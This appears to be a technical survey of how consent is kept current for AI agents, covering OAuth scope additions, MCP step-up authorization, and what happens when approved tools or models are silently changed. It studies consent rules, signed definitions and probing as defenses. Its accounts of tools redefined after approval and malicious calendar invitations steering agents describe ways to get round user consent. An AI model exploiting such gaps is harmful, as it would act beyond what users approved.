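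Google requires developers to get a user's explicit consent before transferring that user's data as part of a sale. Its policies contain no similar requirement for transferring the extension itself, which may give the buyer access to everything the user does from then on. Since 1 August 2026, developers must also tell users if, after installation, they change how they handle data (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). An honest buyer might follow both rules, but they won't stop someone who buys an extension to steal passwords.

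Brinkmann (2024) wrote that browsers do not notify users when an extension changes owners, although popular extensions can sell for five- or six-figure sums. Brinkmann was describing Under New Management, an extension that notifies users when another of their extensions has a new owner. A commenter on Palant's 2016 article had suggested that browsers do this themselves, because people often accept a permission based on who is asking for it.

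Asking for consent again when an extension changes owner would be useful in some cases. LayerX, a security company, found a group of extensions that behaved harmlessly until shortly after their listed owner changed. But this rule would also interrupt users when an extension is sold legitimately. It would have missed the 14 extensions that criminals built themselves in the campaign Socket found, as well as the Cyberhaven attack, in which the attackers stole a login without changing the owner.

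When neither the permissions nor the owner changes, users depend mainly on the store to inspect updates. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, said that a surge in new extensions and updates had lengthened Google's review times. Maddock reports that people at Mozilla review updates to the smaller group of extensions in its recommended program. After the attack, Cyberhaven planned to host its extension itself, have its other software verify that nobody had altered it, and let customers control when a new version reached their computers.

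## Connected accounts: adding scopes under OAuth

An online assistant often needs data that another company holds, such as a person's calendar or mail. Many companies provide access through OAuth 2.0, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012. OAuth lets a person approve limited access to an account without giving the assistant a password. If the assistant later needs a kind of access the person has not approved, it has to ask again, but its existing access keeps working.

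### From a calendar to a mailbox

Suppose a person connects a scheduling assistant to her Google Calendar. The assistant, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) calls the client, sends her to Google's authorization server. The server shows her the access the assistant is requesting and issues credentials if she agrees. The request lists one or more scopes, short strings that each stand for a kind of access, such as `calendar.readonly`.

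The assistant then receives an access token, which it presents whenever it requests calendar data. Access tokens often expire within about an hour. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the assistant exchanges for new access tokens without sending her back to the consent screen.

Some months later, the assistant starts offering to find meeting requests in her mail. It can't use the refresh token to get access to it. "The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt) forbids a client to use a refresh to request any scope the person did not originally grant, and a replacement refresh token must have the same scope as the one it replaces. A refresh takes place directly between the assistant and the authorization server, without the person there to approve a new scope. The assistant has to open the consent screen again and request a mail scope.

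The limit is what the user approved, which may be more than the client has used so far. Parecki (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, proposes a way for authorization servers to tell clients about this unused access. In Parecki's example, a user approves access to a profile and to payments, but the first access token covers only the profile. When the client later needs to make a payment, it uses the refresh token to get a payment token that lasts five minutes, without a new prompt to the user. This leaves thieves less to steal, because powerful access tokens exist only briefly. But the user agreed to payments before there was a payment to consider, much as early Android users approved all of an app's permissions at installation. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, not an IETF standard.

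### Joining a new approval to an old one

Without a standard way to add scopes, developers either request everything at the start or keep track of a separate approval for each feature. Denniss (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*, described an alternative. For the scheduling assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant requests the mail scope when the user first opens the feature that needs it.
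2. The authorization server presents mail as the new item. It normally hides calendar access or marks it as already approved.
3. If the user agrees, the server issues tokens that cover both calendar and mail, so the assistant has only one approval to manage.

The third step depends on whether the client can prove its identity. A confidential client, such as a web service, keeps a secret on its own server. It can set `include_granted_scopes` to receive the old scopes along with the new one. A public client, such as a phone or desktop app, runs on the user's device, where anyone can extract a secret built into the app, so another program may be able to impersonate it. If the impostor asked for something harmless and the server added all the old scopes, the impostor would receive access the user had given to the real app.

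Denniss therefore rules out the automatic method for public clients that others can impersonate. Instead, these clients send their existing refresh token when they collect the new tokens. The server checks that the old token is still valid and belongs to the same client and user, then combines the old and new scopes. An impostor without the old token gets only what the user has just approved.

Showing only the new scopes makes the request shorter but can mislead users. Denniss warns that they may think the list on the screen covers everything the app will have access to, and suggests showing earlier scopes too if nobody can impersonate the client. A person who has already shared her calendar and sees only a request to read mail may not think about what the assistant could learn from the two together. But GMass, which makes a tool for sending bulk email from Gmail, complained in *OAuth incremental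 authorization is useless* that Google's screen listed scopes the user had already granted.

If the user refuses access to her mail, the assistant should keep its calendar access. She therefore loses much less by refusing than she would in Chrome, which disables the whole extension. Denniss also advises clients not to repeat a refused request immediately, because this could produce an endless series of requests and leave the user "feeling badgered".

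The draft also tried to stop developers from requesting extra permissions at the start, the way Android developers had. It would have let an authorization server reject a request that covered more than a single feature needs, such as one for calendar and mail together.

The last version of Denniss' draft expired on 4 November 2020, and the IETF lists it as archived. It never became a standard, but Denniss based it on methods Google already used. A confidential client can get much the same result under the 2012 OAuth standard by keeping its own list of scopes and requesting all of them each time.

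### Who decides, and what works in the meantime

When an app requests a new scope, Google normally asks the account holder to approve it. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, if an app requests two or more scopes beyond basic sign-in details, the consent screen has a checkbox for each. If the scheduling assistant had requested calendar and mail together, the user could have allowed only the calendar. A later request for mail alone has no checkbox, so she can only accept or refuse it. If she refuses, Google expects the developer to turn off the mail feature and ask again only after she has clearly shown that she wants to use it.

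Google applies a similar rule to Apps Script, its system for automating spreadsheets and other documents. In January 2025, Google listed three cases in which Apps Script might request consent again: an update to the script needs additional scopes, the user tries to run a part she did not authorize, or she has revoked the script's access. An update that rewrites the script but needs no new scopes is not on the list.

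With Microsoft work and school accounts, users can approve some permissions themselves if their organization allows it, while others require an administrator. An administrator can also approve an app for everyone in the organization, so an assistant may be able to work with an employee's mailbox even though she never saw a request. If the assistant asks for a permission she isn't allowed to approve, Microsoft tells her that an administrator must approve it. The assistant can keep using the permissions it already has.

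GitHub has a different arrangement for GitHub Apps, which are programs that customers install to work on software projects hosted there. When a developer adds to an app's single list of permissions, GitHub asks the owner of each account or organization that installed the app to accept the change. Until an owner accepts, the app keeps its old permissions there. The developer must therefore support customers who have granted different permissions, but an owner who ignores the request loses only the features that need the new permissions.

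| Service | Who accepts additional access | Until they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Google, personal account | The account holder | Existing access continues |
| Microsoft, work or school account | The user or an administrator, depending on the permission and the organization's settings | Existing access continues |
| GitHub App | An owner of the account or organization that installed it | The app keeps its old permissions |

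An administrator or owner may be deciding about other people's data. Google also exempts some business apps from its checkboxes, including those an administrator has marked as trusted.

An app may need to ask for consent again even when it reduces the access a user has already approved. When a developer switches from a broad scope to narrower ones, existing users' refresh tokens still carry the broad scope. Google's *Examples of Common Issues* advises such developers to ask for consent again so that users receive tokens with only the narrower scopes.

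The passage of time triggers a few consent requests, so nobody has to detect a change first. In 2018, Google announced that users would have to renew consent at regular intervals for apps that read their mail without their regular involvement. This would cover a monitoring service or an agent working in the background. Unlike Android's reset of unused apps, it applies to software that is still active. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, proposes that authorization servers send clients the expiry time of the user's authorization, which would let an agent ask for renewal before its work stops.

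### Changes that leave the scopes the same

Scopes describe an application's access to an account, but not the application itself or what its maker does with the data afterward.

As with Android apps, users see no prompt when a developer starts using their data for a new purpose. If the company behind the scheduling assistant starts using its customers' calendars to estimate how productive they are, the assistant makes the same requests as before. Google's 2022 policy for services that use Google account data required developers to notify users and get their consent before making such a change, but OAuth doesn't enforce that policy.

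The authorization server can't detect a change of model either. It identifies the assistant by a client identifier and, if the client is confidential, a client secret. The company can replace the model and keep using the same identifier, secret and refresh token. The new model has all the access its predecessor had, even if it is easier to manipulate with a malicious calendar invitation. A buyer who takes over the company's servers would also inherit the credentials.

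The service that holds the data can also change what an approval covers. Each authorization server defines its own scopes, and a service can put new functions under an old scope. If a calendar service began storing meeting transcripts with events, an assistant that could read events might be able to read the transcripts too. This could happen without any action by the assistant or its user, and the refresh token would work as before.

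### Requests with more detail than a scope

RFC 9396, an IETF standard from 2023, lets clients request access more precisely. Besides scopes, a client can send a list of structured entries called `authorization_details`. Each entry has a type and can name the permitted actions, the kinds of data and the places where the access applies. A type can also have its own fields, such as the amount, currency and recipient of a payment.

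If a mail service supported such requests, the scheduling assistant could ask to send invitations only to people at the user's own company. A later version that tried to email a customer would exceed that approval, and the service could refuse to send the message until the user agreed. An ordinary scope for sending mail would allow messages to both coworkers and customers. The narrower request brings OAuth closer to an approval that names permitted effects.

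In return, the service has to do more work to define each type, check every action against what the user approved and explain the details on a consent screen. Precise approvals also stop covering what the user needs sooner. Someone who writes to new customers every day would either see many prompts or approve a recipient list so broad that it restricted very little.

When a service refuses a request, the client also needs information about what is missing. Lombardo and colleagues (2025) propose an error message that identifies which authorization requirements the client's token fails to meet.

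### How agents request more access through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools that others run, uses OAuth for web tools that require authorization. Under its November 2025 specification, the client (the software running the agent) first requests the scopes that the tool's server lists when it initially refuses access. If the server lists none there, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The specification leaves the choice of scopes to the authorization server and the user because general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose. The published list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need. If a server instead publishes every scope it supports, the user can face the broadest request before seeing any of the tools work.

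Later additions follow a procedure called step-up authorization. Suppose an agent has permission to read a user's files and tries to change one:

1. The server refuses and returns the error `insufficient_scope`, along with the scope needed to write files.
2. The client starts a new authorization with a larger set of scopes, and the authorization server asks the user if necessary.
3. If the user agrees, the client tries the change again. It should give up after a few failures.

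The November specification let servers name in the error only the scopes the operation needed, add the relevant scopes the client already had, or also add related scopes that "commonly work together". A server that chose the last option would ask the user for access the agent did not yet need.

It also left unclear whether clients should add new scopes to the old ones or replace them. WunderGraph, a software company, ran into this problem and described it in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. Its server named only the scopes each operation needed, as MCP's security guidance recommended, but the client did not keep its earlier scopes. An agent that gained permission to write could thus lose permission to read. Its next attempt to read then failed and started another authorization, in an endless loop.

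The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the client responsible for combining old and new scopes. Servers may name only the scopes the current operation needs, but they should name them all at once so that one action does not trigger several requests in a row.

The revision's wording could still cause repeated requests for access the user has refused. One passage recommends that clients include the scopes the user previously granted, but the step-by-step procedure refers to the scopes the client previously requested. If a user allowed access to the calendar but not to contacts, a client that followed the procedure literally would request contacts again when it needed access to mail.

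Not every client has offered step-up authorization. In February 2026, a user of the AI code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step-up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the program showed the insufficient-scope error but gave no way to approve more access. The user had to log out completely and repeat the whole consent process, which needlessly put every existing permission through the consent screen again because one was missing. This is one person's report about one program.

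Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an agent may keep working long after the user's last action and discover partway through a task that it needs more access. The July revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which would let such an agent keep its existing access overnight, but if it needs a new scope, it may have to wait until someone can respond. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that MCP's procedure checks whether a token has the right scopes, but not how recently a person proved that they were present. A separate OAuth standard, RFC 9470, covers that second check, but MCP's specification does not include it.

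The tool's server determines which scopes each operation requires. If the server's operator changes what a tool does, or rewrites the description the agent reads, without requiring a new scope, the client receives no error and the user sees no consent request.

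## Agent tools: when an approved tool is redefined

Even when a changed tool needs no new scope, the client can detect some changes by comparing the tool's latest definition with the one the user approved. A September 2026 survey found no client that asked users to approve a tool again after such a change. Comparing definitions would also miss changes in what the tool does if its definition stayed the same.

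### How a client lists tools and learns of changes

Suppose the office worker connects her assistant to a mail service through an MCP server, the program that offers the service's tools to agents.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, including its name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts.
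2. The client passes the definitions to the model. To find a message, the model might choose a tool named `search_mail` and fill in its `query` argument.
3. The client may ask the worker to approve the call. Some clients let her save the approval, so that later calls to the same tool run without a prompt.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

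Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It leaves the form of the prompt to each client and has no rule about whether a saved approval still applies after a tool's definition changes.

Servers can add, remove or redefine tools at any time. A server can send a `list_changed` notice when its list of tools changes, but the notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Since the July revision, clients receive these notices only if they subscribe to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each tool list comes with a hint about how long the client can reuse it, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

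### What happens to a saved approval

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) examined eight MCP products on 30 September 2026 to see whether any would ask for approval again when an approved tool began to accept more than before. To test the products they could run, they built a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version dropped a restriction on the tool's arguments and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description.

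| Product | When an approved tool's schema widens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Uses the new definition without asking | Test and source code |
| MCP Python SDK | Uses the new definition without asking | Test and source code |
| Vercel AI SDK | Same by default; an optional check reports any change | Test and source code |
| Visual Studio Code | Approval survives, because it depends on the tool's name | Source code |
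| Claude Code | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop | Not determinable | Documentation |
| Cursor | Not determinable | Documentation |
| mcp-scan | No warning, because it compared only descriptions | Test and source code |

None of the eight was observed or documented to request a new approval. But the evidence is weaker for the four applications people use directly, because Ameur and colleagues read the source code of one and relied on documentation for the other three. The rest are three SDKs, which are toolkits for developers who can add their own checks, and mcp-scan, a security scanner whose makers have since removed its comparison of descriptions.

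Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, is consistent with the survey. Anthropic describes the program fetching the new list when a `list_changed` notice arrives, but describes no new approval step. Claude Code asks before it first uses a server listed in a project's shared configuration file, though sessions without a person at the terminal load such servers without asking. If the connection that carries the notices keeps dropping, Claude Code can wait about six hours before reopening it, and until then it keeps the definitions it last fetched.

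Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains how users can approve a single tool or all tools from a server at once. A command cancels all saved approvals, but the document mentions no automatic cancellation when a tool changes. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a Cursor user complained that the editor offered only a choice between approving each call individually and allowing a tool permanently. The user wanted an option to approve a tool for the current chat only. That would at least limit how long an old approval could apply to a redefined tool.

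People who approve every call have some protection, because a prompt that displays the arguments will show a new argument the first time the agent uses it. A saved approval removes that prompt.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. Of the tools in each server's first version, 32.5 percent had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1 percent were gone, a total of 54.6 percent. In the published packages, developers most often rewrote a tool's description or added a new tool. Changes to a tool's arguments were more common in servers running on a hosting platform.

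The 54.6 percent figure covers each server's whole recorded history, so it doesn't give a monthly rate. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked changes in the official MCP registry, a public catalog of servers, for 89 days from 30 April. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of the servers' entries had changed in some way, and 3.3 percent had a new description. At the 11.9 percent rate, a person with ten servers would see about one changed entry a month.

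Most servers changed much less often than that average suggests. Of those that Bharti observed at least ten times, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5 percent produced 61 percent of all changes. Checking only the servers that had changed before would still miss most new descriptions. Rechecking the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

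Bharti's figures describe catalog entries rather than tools. Each entry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters, and a server can redefine all its tools without changing that summary. An entry can also change because it has a new version number, even when every tool stays the same.

Changes to tools can make an agent perform worse even if they give it no new powers. Liu and colleagues altered 123 servers to imitate real updates and gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes. Task performance fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The operator should find such failures by testing, since a user can't prevent them by approving the tool again.

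### Three rules for asking again

The simplest rule is to pin the tool by tying the approval to a hash of its definition. The client can pin the whole definition or only the input schema. Pinning only the schema avoids consent prompts for trivial edits to the description, but it also misses substantial rewrites of it, which matter because the model relies on the description to decide when and how to use the tool.

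A second rule, taken from software maintenance, is based on backward compatibility. The client asks for consent again only if an update would make a previously valid call fail. This is a sensible way to detect updates that will break programs, but a poor way to decide when consent is needed. The client would ask again when a tool starts rejecting some calls, which gives the tool no new power, but not when the tool only starts accepting more, which may.

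Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when authority widens. Their definition uses the set of calls a schema accepts. Write V(S) for the calls accepted by the old schema S, and V(S′) for those accepted by the new schema S′. The update is backward compatible if

V(S) ⊆ V(S′),

which means that the new schema accepts everything the old one did. Now let K be the arguments that carry authority, and write V_K(S) for all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in an accepted call. The update does not widen the agent's authority if

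V_K(S′) ⊆ V_K(S).

Conversely, the second condition is that the new schema must not allow any combination of these values that the old one ruled out.

An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how an action runs. For example, a limit on the number of search results does not carry authority. When a call omits an argument, the rule uses the schema's default. If the schema has no default, the rule records ⊥, meaning that the server chooses the value.

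#### A new argument in Desktop Commander

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected all others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command.

Every call that worked in the old version still worked in the new one, so the compatibility rule would not require fresh consent. The widening rule would require it. Under the old schema, the agent could not choose a shell, so the only possible value of `shell` was ⊥. Under the new one, it could be ⊥ or any text, so the new set of possible values isn't contained in the old one. A user might have allowed only certain commands because they were safe in one shell. The same text can do something different in another shell, so the old limit no longer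 determines what can run.

The rules differ in other cases too:

| Change to the tool | Pin everything | Pin the schema | Ask when old calls break | Ask when authority widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected in the description | Asks | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Optional `shell` argument added | Asks | Asks | Continues | Asks |
| Optional argument becomes required | Asks | Asks | Asks | Continues |
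| Different behavior, same definition | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The widening rule also requires fresh consent if a server stops labeling a tool as read-only or starts labeling it as destructive. Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between a client and a server and applies the rule. It hides a widened tool from the model while the user decides whether to approve the new version, set a tighter limit or refuse. The server's other tools keep working, whereas Chrome disables an entire extension. If a later release no longer exceeds what the user approved, the tool becomes available again without a prompt.

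#### Deciding which arguments matter

A client can't rely on the server to label which arguments carry authority, since the server's developer is the one making the change. The widening rule therefore treats every argument as carrying authority by default, so a harmless new `priority` option for a report would trigger a consent prompt. The client's maker or an administrator can keep a list of arguments that don't carry authority, but they might include one that does by mistake.

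Ameur and colleagues also tried to identify the important arguments automatically from their names. Judged against human assessments, a quarter of the software's flags were wrong, and it found at most 60 percent of the important arguments. In a staged test, a tool that could deploy only to a test environment was changed to allow other destinations. The software missed the change because the argument was called `env`, which matched none of the suspicious names.

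No program can decide in every case whether all the values one schema accepts are also accepted by another, so the widening rule requires fresh consent when the comparison is inconclusive. In a test on 600 artificial changes, the final version caught all 330 that widened authority, 27 of which an earlier version had missed. It also required consent for 123 of the 270 changes that didn't widen authority. Ameur and colleagues designed both the rule and the test, so other kinds of change may still expose errors.

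### What each rule would have asked

To compare the rules on real updates, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between consecutive releases. In 580 of these, every old call still worked. The compatibility rule would have let all 580 through, although 412 widened what an agent could put in a call.

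Many of the 412 changes would not worry a user. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 76 compatible changes added or widened an argument that carries authority. For example, the web-scraping server Firecrawl added an address it could send data to, and a GitLab server let the agent choose a different target project. In 129 of the compatible changes, the tool began accepting arguments that its schema doesn't name. Such a change might matter a great deal or not at all, and an office worker could hardly tell which from a consent prompt.

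The four versions of the rules would have requested this many new approvals for existing tools:

- Pinning the whole definition would have produced 2,004 requests, including 807 about changes only to a description or title.
- Pinning the input schema would have produced 1,197.
- Asking when old calls break would have produced 617.
- Asking when authority widens would have produced 645, with every argument treated as important.

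The last two totals are close, but the rules require consent for different changes. The compatibility rule would have required it for none of the 412 compatible widenings. The widening rule would not have required it for at least 323 of the 617 changes that broke old calls. The widening rule would have produced 28 more requests in total, replacing many requests about lost functions with requests about new ones.

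The widening rule leads to fewer requests than pinning, but it can miss changes in a tool's behavior because it ignores descriptions. If a developer rewrites a description and changes the tool's behavior at the same time, a client that pins everything asks for consent, but one that applies the widening rule doesn't. People might also find many of the 645 requests unnecessary, but Ameur and colleagues did not measure this.

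### Monthly prompts for a person with ten servers

These totals cover 39 servers over 21 months. Dividing them by 39 and by 21, then multiplying by ten, gives a rough monthly figure for someone who uses ten servers. The release counts imply that the sample contained 26 official example servers and 13 popular servers from other developers, which differed greatly.

| Rule | Average server | Official servers only | Third-party servers only |
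|---|---|---|---|
| Pin everything | 24 | 2 | 69 |
| Pin the schema | 15 | 2 | 41 |
| Ask when old calls break | 8 | 0.4 | 22 |
| Ask when authority widens | 8 | 0.7 | 22 |

The last column is closer to what a person would see after connecting an agent to popular commercial services. Even under the widening rule, they would get a request about a changed tool on most working days. Every rule would also require approval for the 907 tools that servers added during the period, or another 11 requests a month for ten average servers.

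The monthly figures are too low because Ameur and colleagues examined at most 20 releases per server, though the servers they chose had published far more in total, and because some servers probably didn't exist for all 21 months. The changes were concentrated in a few packages. For example, one server for automating mobile phones added two arguments to 37 tools, which accounts for 37 requests. The sample left out servers reached over the web, so the figures may not apply to connected online services.

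The number of prompts could fall most if clients asked once about all the changes in a release, instead of once for each changed tool as the table assumes. The 39 servers had 565 updates in the sample, so even pinning everything would then produce at most about seven prompts a month for ten average servers, or about eight for third-party ones. But each prompt would be longer, and a user might have to accept an important change together with dozens of trivial ones.

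### When the same call does something else

All these rules compare definitions, but a tool's definition doesn't fully determine what it does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. When an agent calls `create_repository` with only a name, the new repository (a place to store a software project) is public in version 1.3.0 but private in version 1.4.0.

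The definitions of the two versions differ, so a client that pins the whole definition could detect the update when it next fetches the list, but that may be too late for a call already waiting to run. Suppose an agent is asked for a private repository. It reads the definition from version 1.4.0, where private is the default, and leaves out the privacy setting. The user approves the call, but before it runs, the operator returns to version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault, and the repository ends up public. The call contains only the tool's name and arguments, not the version the agent wrote it for.

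Kim and Kang reproduced this without creating real repositories. They ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among machines. Whenever an agent had read the new definition but its call reached an old copy, the resulting request was for a public repository. Setting `private: true` in the call prevented the error, as did sending all of a session's requests to the same copy.

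A tool can also change while the user is looking at the approval prompt. In another experiment, Kim and Kang had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol prepare a call that left out the recipient because the tool's definition supplied a safe default. While the call waited for permission, the server switched to a version with a different default and sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The agent's software kept the original call, and all 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient.

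In other cases the definition didn't change. DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, had a read-only mode that was supposed to prevent changes. Version 0.22.2 changed the database anyway when Kim and Kang sent it a particular call, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The tool's definitions were the same in the respects that mattered, so a switch between the versions would not have triggered any of the three rules. This bug was unintentional, but a supplier may also change a tool maliciously after people have approved it.

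### Signed definitions

One proposed defense, the *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, would add signed tool definitions to MCP. The supplier signs the tool's name, version, description, schema and list of permissions with a private cryptographic key. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and the signature. If the server later offers a new signed version, the client shows it to the user and asks for approval again. If the definition has changed but the version number hasn't, the signature check fails and the client warns the user.

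Pinning already detects any change to a definition. A signature adds evidence of who wrote the definition, which helps the client distinguish an announced update from an edit by someone without the supplier's key. Because ETDI requires approval for every new version, it would produce at least as many requests as pinning everything.

Under ETDI, every change in a tool's function is supposed to get a new version and signature. But the signature covers only the tool's definition, and the tool's code runs on the supplier's server. If the supplier changes the code and keeps sending the same signed definition, the signature check still succeeds.

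### Tying a call to the version that shaped it

Kim and Kang's own solution, formation-consistent dispatch, deals with calls that are waiting when a tool changes. When the agent prepares a call, the system records which version of the tool the agent was using. The system can also record one replacement version, but only if analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this call would have acceptable effects when run on it. The call runs on the original version if possible, and can move to the replacement only after the original has been retired.

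In their notation, the versions allowed to run call i at the start are

A⁰ᵢ = {eₛ} ∪ Sᵢ,

where eₛ is the original version and Sᵢ is either empty or contains the one recorded replacement. The system can later remove a version from this set but can't add one. If someone approves another replacement afterward, it applies only to new calls. An old call that needs it has to be prepared again and, where the system requires approval, approved again.

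Whether a changed tool needs fresh consent depends on the individual call. A call that explicitly requests a private repository gets one from either GitHub version, so it can safely move between them, but a call that omits the setting cannot. Kim and Kang tested six waiting calls, three that would stay private on the other version and three that would become public. Their system completed the first three and blocked the rest. Pinning the exact version blocked all six, and approving the whole release completed all six, including the three that became public.

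Six calls are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in use. It also needs more cooperation than a client-side check, because someone has to write and review an analysis for each tool, and the operator has to let trusted software control which version receives a call. When Kim and Kang applied four such analyses to 32 official releases, 29 needed no extra work and three had to go to a human reviewer. If a company keeps its tool's source code private, outsiders can't perform the analysis.

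### Testing what the tool does

A client can check whether a tool has changed, without seeing its code, by sending it test requests. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's responses to a set of valid requests when a user or administrator first accepts the tool. Later, the client secretly selects some of those requests, sends them again and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the remaining differences are too large.

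Chen and colleagues used this method to check 59 tools from 16 published servers repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven tools began giving different responses even though the servers' versions were pinned, three of them after someone reinstalled the same version. A different response doesn't necessarily mean the developer changed the tool, and some of these differences may not have mattered to users.

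The number of tests depends on how much the behavior has changed. Chen and colleagues measure the average difference between two tools' responses, γ, on a scale from 0 to 1. To choose correctly among N tools, one of which is the original, with an error probability of at most δ, their formula requires more than

(2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)

tests. With one original, one replacement and an error probability of 5 percent, this means 36 tests if the average difference is 0.5, but 877 if it is 0.1. A change that appears only in rare cases is therefore expensive to find.

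In a trial with an agent, these checks reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The agent completed as many tasks as before, so its success rate alone would not have revealed that its tools were returning bad data. Two altered tools passed every check because none of the recorded requests triggered their altered behavior.

Repeated testing works better for tools that look things up than for tools that act. Testing a mail tool's sending function would require sending mail, unless the supplier provided a safe copy for testing, and that copy might not behave like the real tool. Repeated testing also can't detect an effect that leaves the tool's responses unchanged.

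## Model swaps behind an unchanged name

The model that directs an agent's tools can change while the tools stay as the user approved them. Most agents send each request over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and specify the model by name. The provider controls which model responds to that name and can usually replace it without anyone seeing a consent prompt.

### From a name to the machine that answers

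Suppose the office worker's mail assistant comes from a small software company that pays a provider for its model. When she asks for a summary of her inbox, the request passes through several steps:

1. The company's software sends the request with a model name. The name can identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot.
2. If the name is an alias, the provider looks up the current snapshot.
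3. A router chooses which machines will handle the request.
4. Those machines run a copy of the model's weights, stored at a certain numerical precision. Storing each number with fewer digits, known as quantization, makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters its calculations.
5. Safety classifiers, separate programs that look for prohibited content, may block the request or the reply.

The provider can change any of the last four steps while the software company keeps sending the same model name. The provider can also edit its own standing instructions to the model.

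*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced `deepseek-chat`, a model alias from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek recorded each one in its release notes, but a program that used the alias would have received the new models whether or not its developer read the notes.

Routing can accidentally change what customers get. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three faults that affected its Claude Sonnet 4 model in 2025, while customers were using the same model name throughout. Routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests, and another fault inserted stray characters into replies.

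Precision and filters often depend on who runs the model. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq hosts the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosting companies Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published this information for each model. They also found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not use, so the same model may answer a question on OpenAI's service and appear to refuse it on Azure.

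### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

Anthropic makes the firmest promise about names. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases any new version under a new ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, these IDs have not included dates, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but identifies a single snapshot. The older short name `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. Even specialists can confuse aliases and fixed IDs. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage and describe IDs of that kind as fixed in another.

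Anthropic's promise does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the software that selects each word from the model's predictions. Anthropic says updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behavior and are the most likely explanation if a stable model ID starts behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI offers dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and shorter aliases, such as `gpt-5`. Both names are due to stop working on 11 December 2026. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias for a smaller GPT-5 model would keep working after its snapshot shut down, but OpenAI lists both for shutdown on the same day. The alias `chat-latest` follows the newest model in ChatGPT. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI records that the alias moved to a newer model on 24 November, says that more such changes will follow, and recommends the GPT-6.2 models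 for software in regular use.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. It promises three months for specialized versions and may give as little as two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026, however, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from its developer service on 14 January 2027. The announcement gives no reason for providing only three months' notice.

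Google makes a looser promise, telling developers that stable models "usually don't change" and giving `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for that model to `gemini-3.6-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Gemini 3.7 Flash had by then been generally available for eight weeks. Google announced both switches in its changelog on the day they took effect, although customers may have heard earlier by other means.

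Later switches came with some warning. On 18 September, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were not being retired and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a site that copies such announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. Google warned that the new model checks tool calls differently, so some tool calls from an agent written for the old model could fail. From 15 December, a successor will answer requests to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 13 October as its most capable model. Google gave two weeks' notice and warned that the replacement can take longer and cost more on complex tasks.

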